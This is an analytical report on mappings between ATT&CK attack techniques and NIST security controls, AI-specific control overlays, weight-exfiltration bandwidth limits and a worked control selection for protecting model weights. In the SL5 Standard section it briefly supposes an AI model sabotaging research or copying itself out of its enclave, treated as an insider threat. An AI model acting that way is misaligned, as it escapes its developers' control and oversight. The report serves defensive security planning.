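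Before the review, each of the 437 candidate pairs had support from the researchers' reading of incident reports and at least one other method, but only 79 (18%) ended up in the mapping. Support from two methods was therefore a poor sign that a pair would survive careful review, which matters for anyone combining mappings.

How much people agree also depends on the rules they adopt. *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations* (2025) maps ATT&CK's mitigations to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The mappers disagreed about when to choose the law's general requirements on confidentiality, integrity and availability over its requirement to limit the exploitation of flaws. They agreed to use the general requirements only when nothing else fitted, and to map each mitigation to only one requirement. Both rules make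 the mapping easier to reproduce, but a team that applied different rules just as consistently could produce a different mapping.

Hamer and colleagues also compared language models with people. Two researchers labelled a sample of 150 pairs and settled their differences, and the chosen model, GPT-4o mini, gave the same answer for 82%. This figure may overstate the model's ability, because most combinations of technique and task are unrelated. If the researchers rejected 85% of the sample, a program that always answered no would have scored 85%. The three models tested also date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

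### Rebuilding the links by machine

If a program could reproduce a mapping from the text of the two catalogs, publishers could update mappings quickly and check them for errors. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, found that most automated mapping links known software vulnerabilities, not security controls, to ATT&CK techniques. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which addresses that vulnerability task, reports a negative result from adding 984 training examples that a language model had labelled. Its publishers released the resulting program so that others could reproduce the result, "not for use".

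Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to reproduce the links between ATT&CK techniques and NIST controls. Both use the MITRE mapping as the reference for correct answers, so they can show how closely a program matches that mapping but not whether the mapping is right.

The lookup step in *SMSI*, a course project at the University of Ottawa, has perfect precision only because its controls come from the same mapping that serves as the answer key. In a more informative experiment without the lookup, the project hid the controls for 94 techniques and tested whether several programs could find them by comparing the text of techniques and controls. The table shows how often at least one correct control appeared among a program's top results.

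| Program | Correct on the first guess | Correct within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBERT, a language model trained on security texts | 45% | 80% |
| SecureBERT with further training on the MITRE mapping | 13% | 50% |
| ATTACK-BERT with further training on the MITRE mapping | 9% | 44% |
| Keyword comparison | 3% | 40% |
| MiniLM, a general language model | 4% | 28% |
| ATTACK-BERT, a language model trained on ATT&CK | 4% | 27% |

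A much simpler program might beat SecureBERT, whose performance the project describes as surprisingly effective. In the data that Rahman and Williams used, SI-4 is a correct answer for 120 of the 135 techniques that have any control, so a program that always answered SI-4 would be right on its first guess for 89% of them. The comparison is rough because the two data sets differ in version and the Canadian project also includes sub-techniques. Still, a test that requires only one correct control per technique is easy to pass when a few controls match almost every technique.

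*SMSI*'s final ranking can't correct errors in the mapping either, because it gives the presence of a pair more than twice the weight of text similarity. For the same vulnerability, an unmapped control can't rank above a mistakenly mapped one, however well its text fits the technique.

Errors can also occur before the lookup. If a vulnerability is matched to the wrong technique, even a perfect lookup returns controls for an attack that the vulnerability doesn't enable. The project tried using a language model, Gemma-4 26B, to match techniques to 419 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. The model's first guess was correct for 52% of the vulnerabilities, and its first five guesses included 35% of all the correct techniques.

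The other paper, *Enhancing RMF and ATT&CK Mapping Accuracy through Sentence-BERT and Mitigation Parameters Integration* (2026), was written for South Korea's military, which has been introducing a risk management framework based on controls like NIST's since April 2024. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, to help suggest the five techniques each of 1,189 NIST controls and enhancements is most likely to mitigate.

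The researchers compared four methods. The first compares a control's text directly with the descriptions of techniques. The second passes the best candidates to a slower model that processes both texts together. The third finds ATT&CK mitigations that resemble the control and takes the techniques that ATT&CK lists under them. The fourth combines the first and third.

| Method | Controls with suggestions | Controls with at least one correct suggestion | Share | Share of all correct pairs found |
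|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 1,189 | 428 | 36% | 1.7% |
| With a second, slower model | 1,189 | 451 | 38% | 1.8% |
| Through mitigations | 419 | 247 | 59% | 1.0% |
| Combination | 1,189 | 880 | 74% | 2.1% |

The paper's main result is a "Recall@restricted" of 0.74 for the combined method. The paper defines this measure as the share of correct pairs that the program finds, counting only controls for which it makes suggestions. The combined method makes suggestions for every control, so by that definition its score should equal its ordinary recall of 2.1%. The published 0.74 is instead the share of controls with at least one correct suggestion (880 of 1,189), which is useful to know but much easier to score well on.

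Even the 880 is hard to explain, because the MITRE mapping has pairs for only about 100 controls and none for enhancements. A program checked against it couldn't be right about 880. The 2.1% recall doesn't fit either, since it amounts to about 105 correct pairs out of roughly 5,000, too few for 880 controls to have one each. The researchers may have added pairs to check against by giving enhancements the pairs of their base controls, but the paper doesn't say so. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 74% isn't reliable evidence of accuracy.

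The ranking of the methods is more plausible. Controls and mitigations both describe defences, so their texts resemble each other more than either resembles the description of an attack. However, MITRE's mappers also went from techniques to controls through mitigations, so a program that does the same has an advantage when it is scored against MITRE's mapping.

The program's apparent mistakes may be its most useful output. Its highest-scoring suggestions outside the answer key include pairing Pre-OS Boot, in which attackers tamper with a computer before its operating system starts, with two enhancements. SI-7(9) requires organisations to verify the boot process, and SI-7(10) requires them to protect the software that controls it. Both pairs are almost certainly correct, and Bodeau and colleagues had already linked SI-7(9) to the technique. The scoring counts them as errors because the MITRE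 mapping leaves out enhancements. A program like this could therefore help people find missing pairs, as the paper suggests, even if its accuracy figures are unreliable.

### Testing a mapping against breaches

Agreement among people or programs shows that a mapping is reproducible. Showing that it helps would require data on whether organisations that adopt the controls paired with a technique suffer less from attacks that use it. None of the mappings compared here comes with such data. CIS used incident data to choose which techniques to count, but didn't compare breaches at organisations with and without its Safeguards. Huff and colleagues tested their selections of mitigations in simulations. FedRAMP and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense relied on expert judgement.

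It is easier to start with a laboratory test. Bodeau and colleagues report that at least one commercial product for automated security testing already uses the MITRE mapping. Such products run attacks against an organisation's defences to see which techniques succeed. Running the same technique with a control on and off, and with several settings, would show what the control does in that environment. It could also have shown, with little effort, that account lockout has no effect on Password Cracking.

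Data on real breaches would show whether the effect holds against attackers who adapt, but they are harder to interpret. If companies with account lockout have fewer breaches than companies without it, the reason could be that they also patch faster or employ more security staff. The comparison would be evidence that investing in security helps in general, but only weak evidence for the mapping between AC-7 and Brute Force.

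A study would have to test the more specific prediction that a mapping implies. Account lockout should reduce breaches that begin with password guessing but make little difference to those that begin with an unpatched server, which the mapping pairs with other controls. If both kinds of breach fell equally, the benefit would probably come from something else that careful companies do.

Such a study needs data on each company's controls, their settings, and the technique the attackers used. Insurers could collect some of this, because they can ask customers about their controls and later see their claims. The settings and techniques are harder to get. Security vendors often label similar behaviour with different techniques, and ATT&CK's own records come mostly from incidents that somebody discovered and published.

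Detection controls are also hard to test by counting incidents. A company that starts reviewing its logs (AU-6) will discover intrusions it would previously have missed, so its recorded incidents may rise as its security improves. Researchers who counted incidents could conclude that AU-6 makes companies less safe. They would avoid that mistake by measuring the losses from each intrusion, or how long the attackers stayed.

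## NIST control sets written for AI systems and AI developers

The mappings compared so far start from attacks on ordinary company networks. AI developers have such networks too, but they also face attackers who copy a model by querying it, corrupt its training data or tamper with the chips it runs on. Three projects have selected SP 800-53 controls with these attacks in mind. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) at MITRE wrote *SAFE-AI*, a guide to selecting and assessing controls for AI systems. NIST has been preparing a series of overlays for AI since August 2025. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI companies. The standard is a draft overlay for protecting advanced models from the most capable states.

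| | SAFE-AI | NIST's AI overlays | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Assessors and designers of AI systems, especially in US agencies | Organisations that use AI, later also AI developers | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Source of threats | ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI | NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | A description of one very capable attacker |
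| Controls assumed to be in place | The agency's own baseline | NIST's Moderate baseline | Most controls from existing high-security baselines |
| Controls selected | 100 | 59 proposed for the first overlay | 43 |
| Status | Published April 2025 | Outline of the first overlay, January 2026 | Version 0.1, March 2026 |

### From ATLAS to controls in SAFE-AI

ATLAS has the same structure of tactics and techniques as ATT&CK. Its entries come from real attacks on AI systems and from demonstrations by security researchers. The version that Kressel and colleagues used has 14 tactics and about 50 techniques. Two of the tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK: ML Model Access, which includes reaching a model through the interface that customers use, and ML Attack Staging, which includes building a copy of the target model to prepare an attack.

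Kressel and colleagues mark 12 techniques as common to ATT&CK and ATLAS, including Phishing, Valid Accounts and Unsecured Credentials. An AI developer could look these up in the MITRE mapping, but would probably find controls for only eight. The other four, such as Active Scanning and Obtain Capabilities, take place before the attacker has any access, and the mapping leaves out most such techniques. The developer would also have to search by name because the IDs differ (Valid Accounts is T1078 in ATT&CK and AML.T0012 in ATLAS).

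SAFE-AI lists threats, such as "model poisoning" and "insecure APIs", that are broader than individual ATLAS techniques. It gives a related technique for each threat but doesn't pair controls with individual techniques. Some of the links between threats and techniques are loose. For example, SAFE-AI links "configuration errors" to Active Scanning, in which attackers probe a network from outside. Scanning can find configuration errors but doesn't cause them.

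For each threat, SAFE-AI describes the concern in a paragraph, lists controls for four elements of the system, and states the risk that remains after those controls are in place. The threat closest to the theft of model weights is "model exposure", in which attackers extract a trained model or learn enough about it to build an equivalent one.

| System element | What it includes | Controls against model exposure |
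|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infrastructure, network, computing and storage | AC-3, AC-6, AC-20, AC-24, CM-7, SC-4, SC-8, SC-28, SC-39 |
| AI platform | Operating system, application software and AI software | AC-3, AC-6, AC-20, AC-24, AU-2, CM-5, SC-4, SC-8, SC-39 |
| AI model | The model and its algorithms | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AC-20, AU-2, AU-3, CM-5, CM-7, SC-4, SC-12, SC-28, SI-20 |
| AI data | Data for training and tuning | AC-3, AC-6, AC-20, SC-4, SC-8, SC-28 |

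The table has 36 entries but only 15 different controls. Four of them apply to every element: AC-3 Access Enforcement, AC-6 Least Privilege, AC-20 Use of External Systems and SC-4 Information in Shared System Resources. Most of the others also limit who can reach the model or make a stolen file harder to read. For instance, SC-28 protects stored information, usually by encryption, and SC-12 covers the management of encryption keys. SI-20 Tainting instead helps to detect a theft, but not prevent it, by planting marked data in a system so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy.

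These controls suit a different attack from the one SAFE-AI lists for this threat, which is Exfiltration via ML Inference API. In that technique, attackers extract information by querying the model. A paying customer can do this with valid access, and none of the 15 controls addresses how many queries a customer may send. Access restrictions and encryption are much more useful against someone who breaks in and copies the weights. ATLAS lists that attack separately, as Exfiltration via Cyber Means.

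SAFE-AI's list of 15 controls also omits all seven controls that the MITRE mapping lists against sending stolen data out unnoticed, such as SC-7 Boundary Protection and SI-4 System Monitoring. The SAFE-AI controls mostly keep attackers away from the model, while the other seven apply when attackers already have the data, so a developer would need controls for both stages. Kressel and colleagues stress preventing exfiltration when they describe the threat, but they list SC-7 only against data poisoning. The list also lacks authentication controls, so it would not lead anyone to multi-factor authentication.

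The number of controls listed for a threat is a poor guide to how much work the threat requires. For model poisoning, SAFE-AI lists only SR-3, which covers supply chain controls and processes. But in describing the threat, SAFE-AI also recommends restricting access to models and data, testing continuously, and recording normal performance for comparison. The explanation covers the threat as a whole and doesn't give a reason for each control, so readers can't tell whether Kressel and colleagues left out the controls for these measures on purpose.

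The statements of remaining risk are more useful. On model exposure, Kressel and colleagues warn that academic papers and other public documents can reveal how a model works, and that users can expose sensitive details through authorised channels during routine use. On the loss or corruption of a model, they warn that access controls don't deal with insiders.

SAFE-AI identifies 100 controls as potentially affected by AI but does not rank them. It is meant to help agencies select and assess controls, and it provides assessment interview questions for each control, organised by system element. Kressel and colleagues expect most organisations to acquire models from others because training is so expensive. They warn these organisations that responsibility for a control is often split between the user of an AI service and its provider. A company that trains its own models has to handle both parts.

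### NIST's overlays

NIST's Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents use the old name.

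NIST published a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and an annotated outline of the first overlay on 8 January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) proposes five volumes:

- IR 8605: overview and methodology
- IR 8605A: using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures
- IR 8605B: adapting and using generative AI
- IR 8605C: security controls for AI developers
- IR 8605D: using AI agents, alone or in groups

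NIST planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The project page listed no public draft when NIST updated it on 20 October, so the first two drafts were nearly four months late by then. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they want.

The outline describes how NIST gets from threats to controls without using ATT&CK. Its staff start with NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and map the attacks and their mitigations to SP 800-53. They then identify which of the resulting controls belong to the Moderate baseline, which they assume the organisation already has. Finally, they tailor the controls to particular uses of AI. Each control's entry will include the number of the attack it addresses, so readers can trace the control back to a threat.

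The first overlay covers AI used to predict when machines need maintenance and to screen job applicants. NIST names 59 controls and enhancements as candidates and says the list is incomplete. It gives 11 of them as worked examples, including SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration. NIST plans to adapt each control's discussion for all 11. Only RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, would also get a recommended parameter value, and none would get new requirements.

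These additions can still matter. AC-6 Least Privilege is already in the Moderate baseline, but the draft discussion applies it to models and data pipelines as well as people. An organisation would then have to decide what an AI model may read or change, a step it might overlook if it thought only of employees' accounts.

Some of the other candidates are hard to trace to attacks on machine learning. PE-9(2) requires automatic control of the voltage supplied to critical equipment, and PE-14(2) requires alarms for conditions such as temperature. Both help keep a system running, but they aren't specific to AI. The list also has no controls from the personnel security family, which is easier to accept for a company that uses AI to screen job applications than for one whose employees could steal a valuable model.

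The developer overlay would link controls to recommended practices instead of attacks. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a mapping from SP 800-53 to two other NIST documents, one on secure software development for generative AI (SP 800-218A) and a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1). SP 800-218A identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and recommends ways to secure them. The description of the overlay includes the phrase "resources pending", so developers have no firm date for it.

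NIST's assumption of a Moderate baseline may not suit developers either. NIST assigns systems to Moderate when a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. That is a reasonable assumption for a maintenance forecast, but much less so for the weights of a model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an analysis by the American think tank FAI, recommends starting from a proven baseline such as NIST's High and recording where AI hardware needs different or additional protection.

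A separate NIST project could eventually help with that hardware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026, analyses threats to the computers, storage and networks in AI data centres. It compares these systems with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, to find threats that the existing work doesn't cover. The draft leaves out buildings, staff and supply chains, and it is groundwork for later guidelines, so it doesn't give developers a control set yet.

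### RAND's five security levels

The SL5 Standard takes its name from a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
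| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

NIST's baselines depend on how much harm a breach would do, whereas these levels depend on who is attacking. A developer may choose the High baseline because it knows the theft of its model weights would be very harmful, but that choice doesn't indicate whether its defences would stop a state attacker.

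According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to attack model weights and estimated how feasible each one is. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, groups them into nine categories, which cover much more than computer networks and include bribery, extortion, reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions, armed break-ins and military takeover. ATT&CK has no techniques for the last two. Elsewhere, RAND's list is coarser than ATT&CK, with a single entry for guessing and cracking passwords, for example.

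*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, well below the top of the scale. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced models and protect them from a determined, highly capable state. He proposes that the US government help build one that can, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

### The SL5 Standard's attacker and its 43 controls

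The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues developed the standard with about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from AI companies and government specialists.

They describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. They focus mainly on an AI company close to automating its own research, since a state could gain a great deal by stealing a model that can improve AI further.

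Besides model weights, the standard covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data going into models, and outputs that someone could use to imitate them. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that an AI model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out, and they treat this as a form of insider threat. This version has no measures specific to that threat, although many of the defences against states would also help.

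The standard doesn't mention ATT&CK in its text or references, and it doesn't reproduce RAND's 38 attacks or link them to controls. The threat model names six broad kinds of attack, such as supply chain compromise and physical intrusion, and the participants used expert judgement to choose controls based on it. The guidance under many controls explains what they are for, but a reader can't start with an attack, such as extortion, and look up which controls address it.

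The 43 controls come from ten families.

| Family | Controls | What they require, for example |
|---|---|---|
| SC System and Communications Protection | 11 | Isolated networks and encryption between chips |
| SR Supply Chain Risk Management | 9 | Inspection of hardware for tampering |
| SA System and Services Acquisition | 5 | Security features in contracts for AI chips |
| SI System and Information Integrity | 5 | Chips that run only signed code |
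| AC Access Control | 4 | Two people to approve sensitive actions |
| PE Physical and Environmental Protection | 3 | Entrances with two interlocking doors |
| PS Personnel Security | 3 | Background checks that depend on the position |
| CM Configuration Management | 1 | A list of software allowed to run near the weights |
| IA Identification and Authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity to each other |
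| PM Program Management | 1 | An insider threat programme |

Nearly half of these, 21, are control enhancements, which the MITRE mapping leaves out. One control, SR-13 on supplier inventories, comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk, rather than from SP 800-53. For ten of the 14 acquisition and supply chain controls, the guidance is mainly to follow SP 800-161, so the standard adds less there than readers might expect from the count.

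Thiergart and colleagues limited this version to measures that take years to prepare, mainly facilities, hardware and a vetted workforce, so the table doesn't rank what matters most against a state. A company can start reviewing its audit logs within weeks, but it can't quickly build a shielded data centre or redesign a chip. This is why ten families, including Audit and Accountability and Incident Response, are missing. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also requires most controls from existing high-security baselines. They plan to build the full overlay on Impact Level 6, a US defence department standard for cloud services that handle secret information.

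### A limit on data leaving the weights' network

The most distinctive requirement is in SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration. NIST requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at an interval they choose. In its discussion of the control, NIST suggests methods such as monitoring for unusual traffic and disconnecting external networks. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights.

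Under SC-7(21), which covers the isolation of system components, each Weight Enclave is a separate network inside a single building. It contains the systems that need direct access to the model weights, such as those for training and running the model, and only approved, signed software can run there. A larger network surrounds it, where staff and AI models can experiment more freely. Neither network is connected to the internet.

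Hardware at the enclave's boundary enforces the limit, so it still works if the attackers are undetected and control the software inside. The protection comes from simple arithmetic:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outbound limit

For example, suppose the weights take up one terabyte.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 125 MB per second (a gigabit connection) | 2.2 hours |
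| 1 MB per second | 12 days |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days |
| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years |

These times assume the attackers use the whole connection, which would block the model's normal output and probably attract attention. If they used a tenth of it to stay hidden, the theft would take ten times as long. But they could also shrink the weights before sending them. A less precise copy a quarter of the size would cut the 116 days to 29.

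The limit also restricts what the company can do with its model. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 100 kB per second allows about 25,000 tokens per second. A company that automates its research might run 10,000 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens per second. Together they would need 2 MB per second, enough to copy the weights in six days. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or releasing only a plan for each experiment and having less capable models outside carry it out. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs.

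The standard doesn't specify the limit or how often to test it. Companies must choose the limit based on the model's size and the attackers they expect, and Thiergart and colleagues list the right values as an open question. A company with a limit of 100 MB per second could claim to have the control, although an attacker could copy one terabyte in under three hours at that rate. An account lockout set at 500 attempts has the same weakness.

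Enclaves in different buildings can't have a direct network connection, so any transfer above the limit has to be carried on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A company also can't sell access to a protected model over the internet. The researchers argue that the most valuable use of such models will increasingly be the company's own research, but companies that depend on income from customers may find that hard to accept.

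The bandwidth limit does little for the research secrets that the standard also aims to protect. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, someone can pass on such a secret in a brief conversation. Any limit loose enough to be practical would let that much information through, so protecting research depends much more on the people who know about it.

### Controls on people

PE-2(3) restricts who may enter a facility without an escort. NIST lets each organisation choose the criterion, such as a security clearance. The SL5 Standard requires the highest of five sensitivity levels, which the SL5 Task Force created because private companies can't grant government clearances. Only staff at this level, the custodians of the weights, may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one level below and visiting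 engineers from suppliers, needs a continuous escort from a custodian, and the company must log all their activities.

AC-3(2) Dual Authorization applies the same idea to actions on a computer. NIST lets organisations decide which commands require two people's approval. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to concentrate on operations involving protected models or their encryption keys, but don't give a list. At least one of the two people must be a custodian for any operation on the weights. The company should enforce this technically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

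Both controls compensate for the limits of background checks. Under PS-3 Personnel Screening, companies ask staff to complete a form modelled on the one for US government clearances and repeat the check every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But they can use only sources legally open to private companies. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that such checks are enough against a state and suggest that the government may have to help. A two-person rule stops one employee who has taken a bribe, but not two who work together. In its discussion of AC-3(2), NIST recommends rotating the duties to make such collusion harder.

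### Security features in AI chips

SA-4 Acquisition Process requires organisations to put security requirements into their purchase contracts. NIST's version is general enough to cover any product. For AI chips, the SL5 Standard names the features a company must ask for:

- an identity built into the chip, which lets it prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware
- memory that the chip itself can close to the computer it is attached to
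- encryption of data travelling between chips
- a check that all code is authorised before it runs
- protection against physical tampering

Weights are usually unencrypted while a chip computes with them. Without protection at that point, an attacker who controls the surrounding computer, or can open it, could read them no matter how well the company had encrypted its disks.

Other controls in the standard depend on this one. For example, SC-49 requires hardware to separate the chip from its host computer, and SI-7(15) requires the chip to check code signatures. A company can't meet either requirement with a chip that lacks the required feature. Under SR-5(2), the company must also test a sample of the chips before accepting them, for instance by checking that they reject unsigned code.

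Existing chips lack some of the features needed. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't control memory isolation alone, because it depends on a protected area of the computer's main processor. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Manufacturers have to add the missing features before they finalise a chip's design, and the features take years to develop. A company that requires them in a contract today may therefore find no suitable chips to buy. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

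## A worked attempt to derive a baseline for an AI developer

An AI developer could try to derive a baseline directly from ATT&CK, which is not the starting point for SAFE-AI, NIST's overlays or the SL5 Standard. It would describe a theft of its model weights as a series of ATT&CK techniques, look up the NIST controls that the MITRE mapping pairs with each one, and adopt those controls. Suppose a company that keeps its weights in cloud storage does this only to stop outside attackers from copying them.

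### Eight techniques on the way to the weights

Organisations often choose techniques from reports on their likely attackers. Here the company instead writes down one plausible intrusion, from the first login to the last upload.

| Technique | What the attacker does | NIST controls |
|---|---|---|
| T1078 Valid Accounts | Logs in as an engineer with a stolen password | 25 |
| T1082 System Information Discovery | Checks what hardware and software the machine has | 0 |
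| T1003 OS Credential Dumping | Copies an administrator's credentials from the machine's memory | 22 |
| T1021.004 SSH | Uses them to log in to a server that can read the weights | 15 |
| T1530 Data from Cloud Storage | Copies the weights | 33 |
| T1030 Data Transfer Size Limits | Splits the copy into small pieces to avoid alarms | 7 |
| T1048.001 Exfiltration Over Symmetric Encrypted Non-C2 Protocol | Sends some pieces over an encrypted connection, separate from the one that controls its malware | 12 |
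| T1567 Exfiltration Over Web Service | Sends the rest through a web service that staff already use | 17 |

Six of the counts come from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's data for ATT&CK 14.1. The Center lists the controls for Valid Accounts on one page and those for *T1530 Data from Cloud Storage* on another. The other four lists are in its full table of pairs. The Center's *T1567 Exfiltration Over Web Service* lists 17 controls for the older version 12.1. Rahman and Williams found no control for System Information Discovery in the version 10 data.

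The company could have chosen other routes. Attackers may find keys left in a file, tamper with software the company uses, or bribe an employee, a threat that specialised insider catalogs cover. Sometimes they need no login, because many organisations have mistakenly made their cloud storage public. They may not need the last three steps either. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account Mappings* describes attackers who copy data to their own account with the same cloud provider. The transfer can stay inside the provider's network, so a defender watching for large uploads to the internet may miss it.

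### From 131 pairs to one control

The eight techniques have 131 pairs in total. Many controls appear several times, so the lists contain only 53 different controls, from ten NIST families.

| Techniques reached | Controls |
|---|---|
| 7 | SI-4 |
| 6 | AC-3, CA-7, CM-6 |
| 5 | AC-2, AC-4, AC-6, CM-2, SC-7 |
| 4 | AC-5, CM-5, CM-7, IA-2, IA-5, SC-28, SI-3 |
| 3 | AC-16, AC-20, RA-5 |
| 2 | AC-7, AC-17, CA-3, CM-8, IA-4, SA-8, SI-7, SI-10, SI-12, SI-15 |
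| 1 | AC-18, AC-19, AC-23, CA-8, CP-9, IA-3, IA-6, IA-8, IA-12, SA-3, SA-4, SA-9, SA-10, SA-11, SA-15, SA-17, SC-4, SC-31, SC-39, SC-43, SC-46, SI-2, SR-4, SR-6 |

Fifty-three controls are a lot to start with, so the company looks for a smaller set that still reaches every technique that has a control. The usual procedure is to pick the control that reaches the most techniques, cross those techniques off, and repeat with the rest. Here it stops after one step, because SI-4 System Monitoring reaches all seven techniques that have a control. Coverage is then seven out of eight, or 88%, and adding more controls can't raise it because the eighth technique has none.

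No sensible company would protect its most valuable asset with monitoring alone. Many of SI-4's pairs also fit poorly with the mapping's rule against controls that only monitor, so the company tries again without SI-4. AC-3 Access Enforcement, CA-7 Continuous Monitoring and CM-6 Configuration Settings then each cover six techniques, the most of any remaining control. AC-3 misses only Data Transfer Size Limits, which any one of six other controls would cover.

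Without SI-4, it takes at least two controls to reach all seven techniques, and 59 different pairs do so. One pair is IA-2 (user authentication) and SC-7 (boundary protection), which is a reasonable start because IA-2 makes it harder to get in and SC-7 makes it harder to get the weights out. Another is CA-7 (continuous monitoring) and AC-7 (a limit on failed logins), but limiting failed logins is useless against this attacker, who already has the right password. The data gives no reason to prefer the first pair.

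If the company requires at least two controls for every technique, still without SI-4, the minimum rises only from two controls to three: AC-3, CA-7 and CM-6.

The longer list of 53 is sensitive to small choices:

- The company may move weights between buildings on disks. Adding Data from Removable Media, with 15 controls, brings in five new ones and raises the total to 58.
- The web service in the last step may be a cloud storage site. The sub-technique for that has at most five controls, compared with 17 for its parent technique.
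- The company may prefer the newest data. In the version 16.1 edition of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1530 Data from Cloud Storage*, penetration testing (CA-8) has disappeared, which lowers the total to 52. The page still has 33 rows because it lists CM-2 twice.

### What the list adds to NIST's baselines

A company that follows NIST's ordinary advice would start from a baseline instead. NIST's baselines already contain most of the 53 controls.

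| Baseline | Derived controls it contains, of 53 | Techniques reached, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31 | 7 |
| Moderate | 44 | 7 |
| High | 46 | 7 |

The Low baseline already achieves the maximum coverage because it includes SI-4. By this measure, a company guarding a model worth billions would gain nothing by moving to the High baseline.

The list is more informative than the coverage figure. Seven of its controls are outside the High baseline, although High contains 370 controls and enhancements according to myctrl.tools.

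| Control | What it calls for | Paired with |
|---|---|---|
| AC-16 Security and Privacy Attributes | Labels on data that systems can use to restrict where it goes | OS Credential Dumping, Data from Cloud Storage, Exfiltration Over Web Service |
| AC-23 Data Mining Protection | Ways to detect and prevent bulk extraction of stored data | Exfiltration Over Web Service |
| SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis | A search for hidden routes by which data could leave | Exfiltration Over Web Service |
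| SC-43 Usage Restrictions | Rules on how people may use certain components | Valid Accounts |
| SC-46 Cross Domain Policy Enforcement | Enforcement of rules where two security domains meet | Exfiltration over an encrypted connection |
| SI-15 Information Output Filtering | A check that a program's output is what it should be | Data from Cloud Storage, exfiltration over an encrypted connection |
| SR-4 Provenance | Records of where systems and data came from | Exfiltration Over Web Service |

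At least three of these belong in a plan to protect weights. AC-23 applies to anyone who reads far more stored data than their work requires. SI-15 could stop a server meant to return short answers from returning pieces of a model. SC-31 matters most to a company that limits its outgoing traffic, because a limit on one connection doesn't help if the attacker finds another. SR-4 is a much weaker candidate, because knowing where a server was made does not stop anyone from uploading a file from it.

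The derivation adds seven controls to the High baseline, but ranking controls by number of pairs would make these additions easy to miss. Five of the seven have only one pair, so a company working down the list from the top would reach them last.

The list also lacks requirements that every baseline contains. NIST's Low baseline requires multi-factor authentication for all users through the enhancements IA-2(1) and IA-2(2). The derived list has only IA-2, which a password can satisfy, and this attacker has a password. The Low baseline also requires companies to generate and review audit records, but the derived list has no audit controls. A company that replaced its baseline with the 53 controls would be easier to steal from, so the list is safe to use only as a supplement.

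### What the list shares with the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard's 43 controls offer a harder comparison, because their authors chose them specifically to protect advanced models from the most capable states.

| Relation to the derived list | Number | SL5 controls |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 8 | AC-4, IA-3, SA-4, SA-11, SA-17, SC-7, SI-3, SR-6 |
| Enhancement of a control on the list | 11 | AC-3(2), AC-4(9), AC-4(15), CM-7(5), SC-7(10), SC-7(21), SC-28(3), SI-3(10), SI-7(9), SI-7(10), SI-7(15) |
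| Enhancement of a control not on the list | 7 | SC-8(1), SC-8(5), SC-15(3), SR-3(1), SR-3(3), SR-5(2), SR-9(1) |
| Whole control in a mapped family, but not on the list | 9 | SA-20, SA-21, SC-13, SC-29, SC-32, SC-49, SR-9, SR-10, SR-11 |
| In a family that the mapping excludes | 7 | PE-2(3), PE-3(8), PE-19(1), PM-12, PS-2, PS-3, PS-6 |
| Not in SP 800-53 | 1 | SR-13 |

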